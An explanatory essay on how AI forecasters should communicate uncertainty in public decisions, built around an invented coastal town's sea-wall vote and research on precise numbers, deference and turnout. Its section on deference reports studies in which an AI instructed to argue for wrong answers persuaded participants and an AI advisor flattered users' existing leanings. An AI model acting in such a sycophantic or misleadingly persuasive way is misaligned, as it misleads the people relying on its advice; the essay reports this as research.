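# How an AI forecaster should present uncertainty to the public without closing down debate

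## What AI forecasters do, and how a forecast can close down a debate

An AI forecaster is an AI system, usually a language model with search and a set research procedure, that estimates how likely future events are. Someone types in a question with a clear answer and a date, such as whether a government will fall before June, and gets back a probability with an explanation. In 2026 the best systems matched the best human forecasters on the questions researchers use to compare them. The systems are also cheap, so their forecasts now reach people who have never hired a forecaster or been trained to read a forecast.

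Such a forecast can help people argue better about a public decision. It can also end the argument early, because an exact figure from an accurate machine looks like the answer to the question under discussion when it usually answers a narrower one. Andy Stirling, a science policy researcher, uses "closing down" for advice that leaves one apparent answer and "opening up" for advice that shows which answers remain defensible and why. Public deliberation, in which the people affected by a decision exchange reasons before it is made, needs the second kind.

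### From a question to a probability

The simplest AI forecaster is a language model that receives one prompt and replies with a number. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) puts this at one end of a scale, with systems that search the open web and keep adding evidence at the other. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) describes asking a system of the second kind, from the company FutureSearch, how likely it was that respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. Within two minutes the system had started three subagents, each working on part of the problem, and opened 16 websites. After five minutes it gave 7%, with its reasons and 212 sources, at a cost of $8. A rival system from the company Preseen gave 8.8%. A human superforecaster, one of the few people with a long record of unusually accurate forecasts, gave 5–10%. The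 agreement is encouraging, but all three could be wrong, and nobody will know before 2040.

In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) describe a system they built at the investment firm Bridgewater, which sends the same question to ten agents. Each agent searches for information, uses the results to write its next query, and eventually gives a probability. The agents work separately, and their probabilities are often far apart because one may miss a crucial article, another may use the wrong base rate (how often similar events have happened before), and language models produce somewhat different text each time they run.

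A plain average of the ten forecasts removes much of this noise. Alur and colleagues also had another model read all ten and merge them, but the merged forecast was worse than the average because the model gave too much weight to outliers. A supervisor model with a narrower task helped. It lists the points on which the ten forecasts disagree and runs new searches on those points, and its revised forecast replaces the average only when it rates the revision as high-confidence.

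The last step corrects for language models' tendency to give forecasts too close to 50%. An event that should get 85%, for example, may get 60%. Alur and colleagues therefore move the forecast away from 50% by taking its log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), multiplying by √3 and converting the result back to a probability. This changes a forecast of 60% to 67%.

Single runs of an AI forecaster can differ widely on the same question. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) follows five runs on whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. All five started at 50%, and they finished with a mean of 57% and a standard deviation of 20 points. The site did not change in time, so the run that ended at 28% was closest to the outcome. That run had dropped to 5% after one search, reasoning that renaming attempts usually fail. It jumped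 to 65% when it found the presidential order and stayed there through seven inconclusive steps. When it submitted its forecast, with no new evidence, the model connected two pieces of information it already had, which suggested that the site used static map images that somebody would have to edit by hand. The other four runs missed this. Averaging is still the better policy over many questions, but a reader who saw only the 57% would not have learned about the static maps.

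### A town votes on a sea wall

In an invented example, a coastal town of 40,000 people is about to vote on whether to build a sea wall for £30m, or £750 a head. The council asks an AI forecaster for the chance that water will top the present defence before 2040. It runs the system twenty times, which would cost $160 at the price Alexander paid. The forecasts range from 22% to 55%, with a median of 37.4%. They differ mainly because they use different estimates of how fast the sea will rise.

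The council now has to describe the forecast in a leaflet for every household. "The chance of a flood is 37.4%" would be easy to write but slightly wrong. The figure is the chance that water tops the defence, so one night of waves slopping over the promenade would count as much as a disaster.

### What the figure means

The 37.4% is a degree of belief that water will top the defence before 2040, given the evidence found in the runs, on a scale from 0 (certain not to happen) to 1 (certain to happen). People can observe whether the water tops the defence, but they can't observe the probability itself. They can observe a record of many forecasts and check its calibration, which is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If the forecasts are well calibrated, 70% forecasts come true about 70% of the time. Tabarrok (2026), in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*, quotes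 a study of about one million questions on four forecasting platforms, where events with a forecast of p% happened about p% of the time. The match was looser in some fields, including highly consequential ones.

Calibration is measured over many forecasts, so it cannot show whether a single forecast was good or bad. In the summer of 2026, top forecasters, human and AI, gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and it did. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, counts this as a failure. This result alone need not be a failure, since about one in twenty events given a 5% chance should happen. Stronger evidence of failure is that forecasts of AI progress have erred in the same direction year after year.

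Calibration alone is not enough. If half of all questions resolve "yes", a forecaster that always answers 50% is perfectly calibrated but useless. The Brier score addresses this by measuring the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If water tops the town's defence, a forecast of 37.4% scores (0.374 − 1)² = 0.392. If the town stays dry, it scores 0.374² = 0.140. A forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

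The Brier score also rewards honest forecasts. If a forecaster believes the probability is p but states q, its expected score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², which is lowest, and so best, when q equals p. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. As a guide to what counts as a good score, superforecasters' median answers scored 0.1110 on one set of 498 questions. On the same questions, single runs of Alur and colleagues' system averaged 0.1182, the mean of ten runs scored 0.1140, and the finished system scored 0.1076.

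None of this justifies the ".4" in the leaflet, which is false precision, meaning that it states the figure more exactly than the evidence supports. The town's twenty runs had a spread of 33 points. Twenty draws from a bell curve span about 3.7 standard deviations on average, so that spread implies a standard deviation of about 9 points. The median of twenty such runs will typically be two or three points away from the median of a very large number of runs. The developer's choices can move the figure further. Stretching 37.4% by the method that Alur and colleagues use would give 29%, and voters wouldn't know that anyone had made this choice.

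Unsupported assumptions are a bigger problem than decimals. In the National Academy of Sciences' *Communicating Uncertainty* (2018), the economist Charles Manski describes policy analysis that makes exact predictions from unsupported assumptions and limited data as "incredible certitude". His example is the Congressional Budget Office, which gives the US Congress ten-year estimates of a bill's effect on the budget with no measure of uncertainty. Science rewards strong findings, the public wants a clear recommendation, and the office's analysts may believe that legislators cannot cope with a range, so Manski does not accuse such analysts of fraud. Rounding the council's figure to "about 40%" would fix the false precision, but the incredible certitude would remain as long as the figure depended on an assumption about sea level that the leaflet left out.

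### How accurate the systems are at the end of 2026

The best-known comparison of AI and human forecasters is ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. It combines questions that software generates from data series, such as share prices, with questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported in October 2025 that the best model had a Brier score of 0.101, against 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). In July 2026, its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters on the market questions, which more often call for judgement about one-off events.

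Harford (2026) reports in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that, by the autumn, superforecasters scored 68.9 on the benchmark's index and the best specialised AI scored 68.8. Ordinary people averaged 62.8 and language models without special tuning a little over 61. The index is 100 × (1 − √B), where B is the average Brier score, so perfect foresight scores 100 and always forecasting 50% scores 50. The top scores are therefore well above guessing but far below perfect foresight. Harford explains that a forecaster would score 68.9 by giving a 68.9% chance to every event that happened and a 31.1% chance to every event that didn't.

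The comparison is weak in one respect: the superforecasters answered their questions in 2024, while the AI systems are answering new ones. The institute compares them using a statistical adjustment that it says grows less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters of 2024 worked largely alone and seldom updated their forecasts, whereas they normally work in teams, which do better. This point is fair, though Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' work.

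AI forecasters may also be copying market prices. Good Judgment notes that one earlier model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices in its prompt. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) checked the benchmark's 527 forecasters in August and found none, superforecasters included, that demonstrably beat the market price it had received. This matters to the town because no market quotes a price for its sea defence. Some evidence suggests that the systems can forecast well without a market price. On a small set of ForecastBench's market questions, Alur and colleagues' agents, using search but no prices, scored 0.085 against the market's 0.096 (lower is better). On a larger and harder set, the market beat their system, 0.111 to 0.126.

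Those tests used past events, so a search can turn up information from after the forecast date. The forecasting website Metaculus, in *AI Forecasting in 2026*, distrusts claims of parity based on such tests. Its own contest, FutureEval, gives bots and professional forecasters the same questions about future events. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points a question (p = 0.935). If the two sides were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 94% of the time. A year earlier the professionals had led by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still finished above every individual bot.

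In the spring round, the professionals led the bots by 1.25 points, with a 95% interval running from a bot lead of 2.37 to a professional lead of 4.87, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*. Chance could explain that gap, but this does not prove that the two groups are equally good. An AI has won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, De Neufville (2026), who forecasts and works with Preseen, regards results in these open tournaments as closer to exhibition matches than to strict head-to-head tests.

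Still, ForecastBench and FutureEval have different weaknesses and give similar results, so rough parity on short-range questions seems a reasonable conclusion. FutureEval's spring round, according to Metaculus, used 297 questions about events that resolved between January and May 2026. Murphy's questions about data series looked 7, 30 or 90 days ahead. The sea wall question looks fourteen years ahead, and no language model has existed long enough to have a record at that range. Assuming that accuracy over months carries over to 2040 because that would be convenient is what Manski calls wishful extrapolation.

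### Who uses the forecasts

Traders adopted these systems early. One founder told Alexander that the company's AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. Human forecasters use AI to gather information and check their own analysis. Good Judgment uses it for everything from question writing to reports, with people involved in client work. Public bodies are trying related tools. EconoTimes' *Czech central bank AI matches economists in GDP forecasts* (2026) reports that a machine-learning model at the Czech National Bank forecast quarterly GDP with an average error of 0.22 percentage points, compared with 0.21 for the bank's economists.

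A trader can use a bare probability by comparing it with the price and deciding whether to bet. De Neufville points out that most decision-makers have no such rule and find it hard to use the probability of one outcome on its own, and the household with the leaflet is in the same position.

### Four ways to close a debate

Deference is the most obvious danger. A resident who reads that the machine matches the world's best forecasters may stop examining its reasons, and so may the retired harbour master who knows that the north end of the defence has been sinking for years. Some deference is sensible, since most residents know little about storm surges, but it does harm when people who do know something keep it to themselves. The static maps on WorldAtlas were a single overlooked fact, yet they mattered more than everything the other four runs had found. Manski calls the settled form of this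 deference "conventional certitude", meaning a figure that society accepts as true but that may be false.

People may also mistake a question of value for a question of fact. To vote on the wall, residents have to judge how bad a flood would be and who should pay to prevent one, and the forecast covers neither. Suppose, for simplicity, that the wall works perfectly and a pound in 2039 counts the same as a pound today. Building is then worthwhile if the probability times the loss is more than £30m. A resident who counts only repair bills, and puts the loss at £60m, would build if the probability were above 50%. A neighbour who also counts months in temporary housing and the ruin of the high street puts the loss at £120m, and would build above 25%. These percentages are their decision thresholds. Both can accept the 37.4% forecast and still vote on opposite sides. A leaflet that said "the chance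 is only 37.4%, so the wall is unnecessary" would present the first resident's values as if they followed from the forecast. Manski describes advocates doing this deliberately, by looking for a model that supports their conclusion, but a careless writer can do it unintentionally.

A forecast can also narrow debate by hiding some of the options. The council asked about the present defence, so the choice appears to be between building the wall and doing nothing. Nobody has argued against raising the existing defence a little, moving the lowest houses, or waiting five years for better measurements, but these options are left out of the discussion. De Neufville thinks AI could help people consider more options, because it makes detailed answers about many alternatives practical. Comparing alternatives requires conditional forecasts, which give the probability of one event if another happens.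 Alexander reports that AI systems did significantly worse on these when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year ago, and that the experts Alexander consulted still thought them worse than top superforecasters.

Some residents will also stay at home, because an evening in the town hall looks like a waste of time if a computer can produce the answer in five minutes. Their absence takes their values and local knowledge out of the discussion, as well as their views on the probability, whereas people who defer to the forecast on the probability can still turn up and argue about who should pay. The town also misses out on what it would have learned by working through the question together, which Harford counts as part of a forecast's worth.

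A designer trying to avoid these problems can overcorrect and produce doubt too general to be useful. "Sea levels are uncertain, experts disagree and unforeseen events may occur" is true of every coastal town in every year, and gives residents nothing to argue about. Such doubt also favours one side. In the town, delay means no wall, so vague doubt helps those who don't want one. The tobacco industry argued that the health effects of smoking were uncertain, an abuse that Laura Helmuth of *The Washington Post* recalled in the same National Academy of Sciences session at which Manski spoke. Language models tend towards vague doubt without anyone intending it. Alur and colleagues found them giving 95% to outcomes that were already certain, with the explanation that "unexpected things might happen, and we need to be safe". A sentence such as "the runs differ mainly in how fast the sea will rise"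 admits just as much uncertainty, but gives residents something specific to ask the engineer about.

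## Does a precise forecast crowd out debate? The evidence

The worry about printing "37.4%" in the leaflet assumes that readers take an exact figure as a sign of confidence, that they defer to a source that seems confident, and that people who defer then argue less or stay at home. Experiments on decimal places contradict one another. There is direct and fairly strong evidence that people follow AI advice even when it is wrong. Lopsided election forecasts reduced voting in a paid game, but that experiment involved neither AI nor discussion. The claim that people who defer to an AI forecast argue less about a public decision is mostly inference.

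### Do exact figures look confident?

Two experiments by Jerez-Fernandez, Angulo and Oppenheimer in 2014 are the usual evidence that precise numbers make people seem more confident and affect whose advice others use. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me*, volunteers in one experiment read other people's answers to geography questions, such as 21 miles or 20.85 miles, and guessed how confident each person had been. They rated people who gave more digits as more confident. In the other, players in a game like the television show *The Price Is Right* heard price suggestions from an audience and preferred advisers who said $63 to those who said $60.

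People may pick this up from ordinary conversation. *The power of precise numbers* (Zhang and Schwarz, 2013) starts from the philosopher Paul Grice's idea that cooperative speakers give as much detail as their listener needs and no more. A fan who reports a marathon winner's time as 2 hours, 48 minutes and 2.92 seconds presumably has a reason for mentioning the hundredths. In a pilot study, 82% of 45 people thought such a report was more likely than a less precise one to indicate a close race.

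If precision persuades this way, it should have no effect when nobody chose the number. Zhang and Schwarz asked 112 people to estimate what a shop pays for a DVD drive that it sells for $30 or $29.75. When the shop quoted the price, their estimates were $8.20 below the round price but only $4.70 below the exact one. When a computer program supplied the price, as an average across three shops, the gaps were similar, at $7.60 and $8.10. The extra detail also had to be relevant to the estimate. People who read that the fifth-ranked basketball player in a league made 50.2% of his shots guessed 47.3% for the eighth-ranked player, while those who read "50%" guessed 41.0%. When people guessed for the 108th-ranked player, the extra digit made no significant difference.

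The computer result is suggestive, but the evidence is weak. It comes from four groups of about 28 people, and the difference between human and computer was only just statistically significant (p < 0.04). Another possible explanation is that readers ignored the extra digits because the program reported an average, and averages usually have decimals whoever calculates them. Readers have the same reason to ignore the decimal in the council's 37.4%, which is the median of twenty runs.

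The effect may not hold for official figures, even those produced by people. A Danish survey of 1,505 people in 2014 tested it in three ways. Half the sample chose which of two economic forecasts they trusted more. About 52% preferred growth of 1.463% to 1.5%, but 76% preferred 1.5% to 1.537%, so most were choosing the lower forecast rather than the more exact one. The other half rated their confidence in one figure at a time, from 0 to 10. Round and exact figures for a town's budget cuts both averaged 4.7, and the round growth forecast scored slightly higher than the exact one (5.2 against 4.8). Everyone also judged how likely the government was to meet three targets, and decimals clearly made success seem more likely for only one of them. Decimals were no more persuasive when people were told that scientific experts, rather than political consultants, had helped set the targets.

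It is unclear how this research applies to a conversational AI. The AI's forecast comes from a procedure, like the program's average price, but readers get it in a sentence addressed to them, from a system that will answer follow-up questions. Zhang and Schwarz's result implies that decimals should make the forecast more persuasive if readers think of the AI as a speaker that chose to say 37.4%, but not if they think of it as a calculator.

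Experiments on automated sources have produced conflicting results. *When do you trust AI?* (Kim, Giroux and Lee, 2021) reports five studies of shoppers who received information from an AI. They rated exact information more highly and were more willing to act on it, apparently because they trusted it more. *Risk Estimates From an Online Risk Calculator Are More Believable* (Witteman, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2011) reports the opposite among 3,422 American adults. A mock website gave each of them a lifetime risk of kidney cancer, either as 2% or as a nearby figure with one to three decimals, such as 1.9% or 2.133%. The share of people who rated the risk highly believable was 7 to 10 percentage points higher for the whole number than for the decimals. With decimals, the odds of recalling the risk even roughly were 30 to 39% lower. However, the number of decimals had a tiny effect on average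 belief, accounting for about 0.3% of the variation.

Shopping and cancer are different enough to explain some of the conflict, and neither experiment used a modern chat model. Decimals may also fail to add credibility when an outcome is very uncertain. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* describes a principle from the psychologists Budescu and Wallsten that the precision of an estimate should reflect the uncertainty of the outcome, so a communicator loses credibility by giving a point prediction for something nobody can calculate. Flooding over fourteen years is close to being such a case. The council should drop the ".4" in any case, because the evidence behind the forecast doesn't justify any extra persuasion it adds, and if it adds none, it only makes the figure harder to remember.

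### Do people defer to a confident machine?

People defer more to an AI's prediction when they can see that its confidence is high. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020), 72 people made predictions, saw an AI's prediction, and then gave a final answer. In some conditions they also saw the AI's confidence score. When the score was above 80%, seeing it made people significantly more likely to switch to the AI's answer when they disagreed with it. Without a score, they followed the AI at about the same rate however confident it was. Much of this deference was sensible, since the AI was right 75% of the time and people alone were right 65% of the time.

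The more worrying case is an AI that is wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants answer 30 questions, mostly about physics and probability, and then discuss five of them with an AI for up to five minutes each. The researchers had instructed the AI to argue for a particular answer, which was right every time, half the time or never. Participants who learned the correct answer after each conversation adjusted well to the AI's reliability, following the reliable AI 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Those who never learned the correct answers did not adjust. The always-wrong AI persuaded them 48% of the time, and the always-right AI 38%.

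Trust in AI was high from the start and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes. People also trusted AI more than they trusted other people. In the experiment that compared the two, participants followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time.

These figures probably overstate how easily an AI forecaster would mislead a town. Jones and colleagues chose questions that people get wrong. In a trial run, students averaged 47% on questions with two possible answers, no better than guessing, so participants had little knowledge of their own to rely on. The AI was also trying to win the argument, which a forecaster shouldn't do. But the result about feedback fully applies to the sea wall, because residents may wait until 2040 for any feedback. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* reports that sounding confident backfires when people can check a speaker's accuracy,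 which residents can't do with a fourteen-year forecast.

Jones and colleagues found that a conversation with the AI was substantially more persuasive than a static hint, such as a line saying that the correct answer is A. A figure in a leaflet is closer to the static hint. If the council also puts a chatbot on its website to discuss the flood forecast, the chatbot will probably influence residents more than the leaflet does, so designers should test it more carefully.

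If individuals defer, a whole town could come to think alike. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, measured something close to this with 1,500 participants and 30 kinds of decision, including how to divide money and whether to support a public policy. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then talked to an AI before deciding. The AI flattered them and gave 63% more arguments for their leaning than against it. Its advice still brought people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together, although 82.3% of the 249 researchers they surveyed expected it to push them further apart.

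Whether that counts as narrowing debate depends on why it happened. Some of the convergence came from learning, since people who talked to the AI became 0.12 standard deviations more accurate on questions with a correct answer. Choices also converged more when the AI raised a larger share of opposing arguments and stated more facts. A good public meeting should have the same effect. But choices converged about as much on questions with no correct answer, and people became more confident in their decisions. If the question were about the sea wall, a resident who gave up a well-founded minority view would look the same in these data as one who dropped a misunderstanding. The time people spent chatting was unrelated to how far their choices converged, so longer conversations would not obviously help.

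*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared three language models from different companies on 568 Metaculus questions and found that their errors were strongly correlated, at 0.77 on average. Some of this correlation is automatic, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models. Two forecasters who answered every question with 40% would have perfectly correlated errors. Even so, similar answers from three AI assistants give a resident much weaker confirmation than they appear to.

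Spiro also checked whether human forecasters had started to copy the models. On 179 questions that were open before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, the crowd's forecast shifted towards what the models would have forecast, but the shift was no longer significant after Spiro accounted for both moving towards the truth. This is only weak reassurance, because the study had just a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and it measured the crowd's forecast only about two months after the launch, when few people had started using AI in their forecasting. The participants were also experienced forecasters who were more accurate than the models, so they had less reason to defer to them than someone reading a council leaflet would.

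People can still use advice from AI systems that disagree. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes an experiment in which people consulted panels of three or five AIs. With three, most decisions became more accurate whether or not the panel agreed. With five, a nearly even split seems to have left people too uncertain to decide well. A council that shows residents how its twenty runs differed therefore needs to explain the difference, because seeing the split alone may only confuse them.

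### Does a forecast keep people at home?

The most thorough evidence on participation comes from elections. In *Projecting Confidence*, Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020) studied what happened when American news coverage moved from polls, which estimate a candidate's share of the vote, to forecasts of the candidate's chance of winning. A small lead in the polls can mean a high chance of winning. A candidate on 52%, with a margin of error of 4 points, sounds roughly tied but has an 84% chance of winning under the usual assumptions.

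In one survey experiment, 4,151 people read a forecast for an imaginary Senate race between a candidate who shared most of their views and one who didn't. Some people saw the first candidate's expected share of the vote, which varied from 45% to 55%. Others saw the matching chance of winning, from 13% to 87%, and a third group saw both. People who saw the chance of winning were 7% more certain who would win, and they expected a more decisive result. Those who read that the candidate had an 87% chance expected a vote share of 64.6% on average, compared with 56.5% among those who read the matching vote share of 55%.

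Part of the reason is that some people confuse a candidate's share of the vote with the chance of winning. Across the experiment, 38% of people gave the same number for both. Among those who saw only a chance of winning, 8.6% gave almost exactly that number as the vote share. Adding a margin of error to the vote share had no effect.

Critics replied that the experiment shows people being too cautious about probabilities, and the data partly support them. People who read that the candidate had an 87% chance of winning put that chance at only 69.9%. But people who read the vote share instead put the chance of winning at 59.6%, which was further off. Each format helped people estimate the quantity it stated but misled them about the other. The researchers answered that they had claimed only that a chance of winning makes people more certain than a vote share does, and their data support that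 narrower claim.

The two formats were also less equivalent than Westwood and colleagues assumed. Half of the people who saw a vote share without a chance of winning also saw a margin of error of 2 points. Taken at face value, a 55% share with that margin puts the candidate about five standard errors ahead, which implies almost certain victory rather than an 87% chance. The two differ because the researchers calculated the margin from the error in the average of twenty polls, but the chance of winning from the much larger spread of individual polls. Readers ignored the margin, so this probably did not affect their answers, but it shows that even specialists can easily make mistakes when converting between two descriptions of the same forecast.

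To see whether forecasts change behaviour, Westwood and colleagues then had 1,171 people play an election game. Each player started with $15 and joined a team for each of five rounds. Voting cost $1. Players gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it didn't. Before deciding whether to vote, players saw their team's vote share in a supposed poll of the players and its chance of winning, both generated at random by the researchers. The further the chance of winning was from 50%, the less people voted. A 20-point lead over even odds cut voting by 3.4 percentage points (95% interval 1.8 to 5.1), and a 40-point lead cut it by 6.9. The vote share had no detectable effect.

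That contrast is less sharp than it sounds, because the estimated effects per percentage point were similar, at 0.17 for the chance of winning and 0.13 for the vote share. The vote share estimate was also very imprecise, since vote shares only ranged from 40% to 60%. Players may have just reacted to how far a number was from 50. If so, chances of winning discourage voting mainly because the numbers are more extreme.

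A stronger objection is that not voting was usually the right choice. A vote could change a player's winnings by $4 at most, so paying $1 to vote made sense only if the vote had more than a 25% chance of deciding the result. In a group of any real size, the chance was almost never that high. On this view, the forecast helped players stop wasting money. Westwood and colleagues tested a version of this by telling other players different group sizes, from about 32 to about 512 members. Group size should have mattered to players who were doing the calculation, but it made no difference. People seem to have had a rough sense of whether their vote could matter, which the forecast changed.

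The game's results may not carry over to real elections. In the survey experiment, about 93% of people said they would vote whichever forecast they saw, and separate experiments with 854 people found no significant effect of the format on voting intentions (p = 0.13). Westwood and colleagues reply that saying you will vote takes no effort, which is why they built a game in which voting cost money. Sceptics answer that many things affect whether people vote, and that one number on a website is unlikely to change turnout much. The researchers suggest that forecasts could have mattered in 2016, when published chances of a Clinton victory ranged from 70% to 99% and she lost Michigan by 0.2 points. That is possible, but they have no field experiment to support it. The best evidence they cite from real voting comes from French overseas territories, where turnout was 12 points lower when people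 voted after exit polls were released. An exit poll comes close to announcing the result, so a forecast should have a smaller effect.

Westwood and colleagues' forecasts concerned the vote itself, so people could take a lopsided figure to mean that the contest was nearly over. The council's 37.4% concerns the sea, not how the neighbours will vote, and a resident who accepts it has as much chance of affecting the result as before. The finding applies much more directly if someone asks an AI forecaster whether voters will approve the sea wall, as someone surely will before polling day. An answer of "87% likely to pass" could keep both supporters and opponents at home. Designers have good reason to treat forecasts of a group's own decision more cautiously than forecasts of the facts it is deciding about.

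### Does AI advice weaken the discussion itself?

None of the experiments described here compared how long or how well groups talked after receiving an exact AI forecast or a vaguer one. The nearest evidence comes from groups that used AI in other ways, and much of it is encouraging.

*Knowledge-Certainty Diversity Predicts Human-Human and Human-AI Open-Ended Discussion Synergy* (Sheffer, Miron and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which medical students answered exam questions, discussed them, and answered again. Accuracy rose when students talked in threes and when they talked one-to-one with an AI, and it rose for the stronger partner as well as the weaker one. When AI models talked only to each other, the weaker model's accuracy rose from 71.9% to 78.0%, but the stronger model's fell from 80.3% to 77.7%. Each setting had only 30 students. Those who talked to an AI chose which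 questions to discuss, so the settings are not strictly comparable.

Sheffer and colleagues' explanation is still useful. Discussion helped when one partner tended to be right on the questions where the other was unsure. Disagreement alone wasn't enough, because neither partner would know whose answer to keep. The retired harbour master is such a partner for an AI that found no survey of the sinking north end. The benefit depends on the harbour master speaking up and on the AI saying clearly what it is unsure about, because a figure of 37.4% alone wouldn't prompt the correction.

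Residents may also come to a meeting with arguments that an AI assistant wrote. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), people and AI agents exchanged messages in pairs over 40 rounds. People were less willing to adopt a partner's proposal if they thought the partner was an AI, but this reluctance weakened in groups with a high proportion of agents. If that carries over to public meetings, people might resist a single AI forecast but still drift towards a view that they hear from many people.

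In the largest of these experiments on group discussion, *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026), 1,173 Americans discussed a disputed policy, such as police use of live facial recognition, in 391 groups of three. For seven minutes beforehand, some people watched an unrelated video, some wrote answers to questions about their own views, and some talked to a chatbot. The chatbot asked what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason, but didn't give answers. It was told to stay neutral, and if people wanted facts, it suggested they look them up.

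The chatbot groups then had better discussions, scoring 0.31 standard deviations higher than the video groups and 0.27 higher than the writing groups. The score measures how far members gave reasons, respected counterarguments and tried to find common ground. The gain was largest in groups whose members disagreed. The same model ran the chats and scored the discussions, so it may have favoured a style of argument it had encouraged. Li and colleagues checked its scores against another model's and against human judgements of 108 messages, and found good agreement.

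People who had talked to the chatbot tended to change their opinions during that private conversation, while the others changed theirs after talking to the group. The AI improved the group discussion but also moved some of the changes of opinion out of it. That could be an acceptable trade-off for a town, but residents would hear less of what had persuaded their neighbours.

Mellers, Tetlock and Arkes found that forecasting tournaments, in which people give probabilities for political events and earn scores for accuracy, reduce political polarisation among participants. This is good evidence that putting a probability on a disputed question need not close down debate. It is weaker evidence that a printed AI forecast is harmless, because tournament participants work out their own probabilities and later see how accurate they were, while a resident reading a leaflet does neither. The council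 could adopt the first of these practices by asking people at the meeting to write down their own probability of a flood, with a reason, before they see the AI's. Estimates such as the harbour master's 60% would then be on record before the AI's figure could influence them.

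## Deciding what should stay open and what should not

Deciding whether a town should build a sea wall involves several kinds of questions. The tide gauge shows how far the sea has risen since 1990. Nobody yet knows how far it will rise by 2040, and people disagree about what the beach is worth. If an AI forecaster treats these all the same way, it will close questions that residents ought to argue about, or raise doubts about things they already know. Designers therefore need to separate the parts of a question before they choose between numbers, words and charts.

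### Four states of knowledge

In *Opening Up the Politics of Knowledge and Power in Bioscience*, Stirling (2012) sorts questions by how confident people are about which outcomes are possible and how probable each one is. "Risk" means they are confident about both. "Uncertainty" means they know the possible outcomes but have no firm basis for the probabilities. This is much narrower than the word's everyday meaning. "Ambiguity" means they disagree about what the outcomes are or which of them count as harm. "Ignorance" means they are confident about neither the outcomes nor the probabilities.

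If a town's tide gauge has run for ninety years, the chance that a storm will lift the sea a metre above the predicted tide this winter is a question of risk, and a single probability answers it well. In *Keep it complex* (2010), Stirling accepts this approach for airline safety statistics and the epidemiology of familiar diseases, but warns that surprises can upset the figures even there. A single probability also suits short-range questions of a type on which AI forecasters already have a long record.

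The speed of sea-level rise up to 2040 is closer to uncertainty, because residents know what a faster rise would mean for them but experts have no firm basis for choosing between the estimates. Stirling recommends varying the disputed assumption and reporting how the answer changes. The forecaster would tell the town that the chance of water topping the defence is nearer 22% if the sea rises slowly and nearer 55% if it rises fast. The forecaster could also use scenarios, which describe whole futures.

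Ambiguity can remain after the event. If waves cross the promenade in 2039 and fill a few cellars, residents who agree on every measurement may still disagree about whether that was the flood they voted on. Stirling thinks much of the argument about genetically modified crops is like this, because people mean different things by harm, from damage to health to the loss of small farmers' livelihoods. A better forecast won't settle these arguments, but people can see how the ranking of the options depends on what they count as harm.

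One way to do this is multicriteria mapping, in which people score the options, weight the criteria and see how the rankings change. Stirling and colleagues used it in 1999 to study science advisers' views on genetically modified crops. Civil servants said the results would be "absolutely no use" in policymaking, but Mo Mowlam, the minister responsible, liked having the alternatives laid out. This is only one minister's reaction, reported by a researcher who favours the method, but it counts against the common assumption that politicians can only use a single answer.

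Ignorance covers outcomes that nobody has thought of. Certain industrial chemicals seemed harmless until scientists realised that they were damaging the ozone layer, and earlier risk assessments could hardly give a probability for something they didn't list. An AI forecaster can't list such outcomes either, but it can help residents compare how well each option would cope with a surprise. Stirling suggests doing this by asking how reversible a choice is and how easily people could change direction later. An earth bank that engineers can raise in ten years leaves more room for error than a concrete wall designed for one sea level.

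These labels describe how people regard their knowledge, which Stirling calls inherently subjective, so a designer can't compute them once and build them into the system. The system should give its reason for treating a question as one of risk or of uncertainty, so that someone who knows more than the AI, as the harbour master does about the north end of the defence, can object.

### The case for always giving a probability

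Many statisticians would reject the distinction between risk and uncertainty. *Towards inclusive social appraisal* (Stirling, Hayes and Delborne, 2018) describes the Bayesian view that probabilities are degrees of belief and the only coherent way to compare options with uncertain outcomes. According to the *Introduction to the Special Issue on Climate Ethics*, the philosopher Dominic Roser argues that policymakers almost always have some probability to work with. In his view, they should use even a poorly founded one if it is the best available, and the distinction then makes no practical difference.

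This objection is strong in the town's case because residents have to vote. Someone who votes against the wall is acting as if the chance of a flood were fairly low, even if they never name a figure. An AI forecaster can also produce a probability for almost anything, so refusing to give one can look like withholding information.

Roser and Stirling disagree less than they seem to. Stirling accepts that people can assign subjective probabilities under uncertainty, and denies only that calculation can turn them into one objective value. A forecast of "about 40%, depending mainly on a disputed estimate of sea-level rise" should satisfy both, because residents get a figure they can use and can see which estimate to question.

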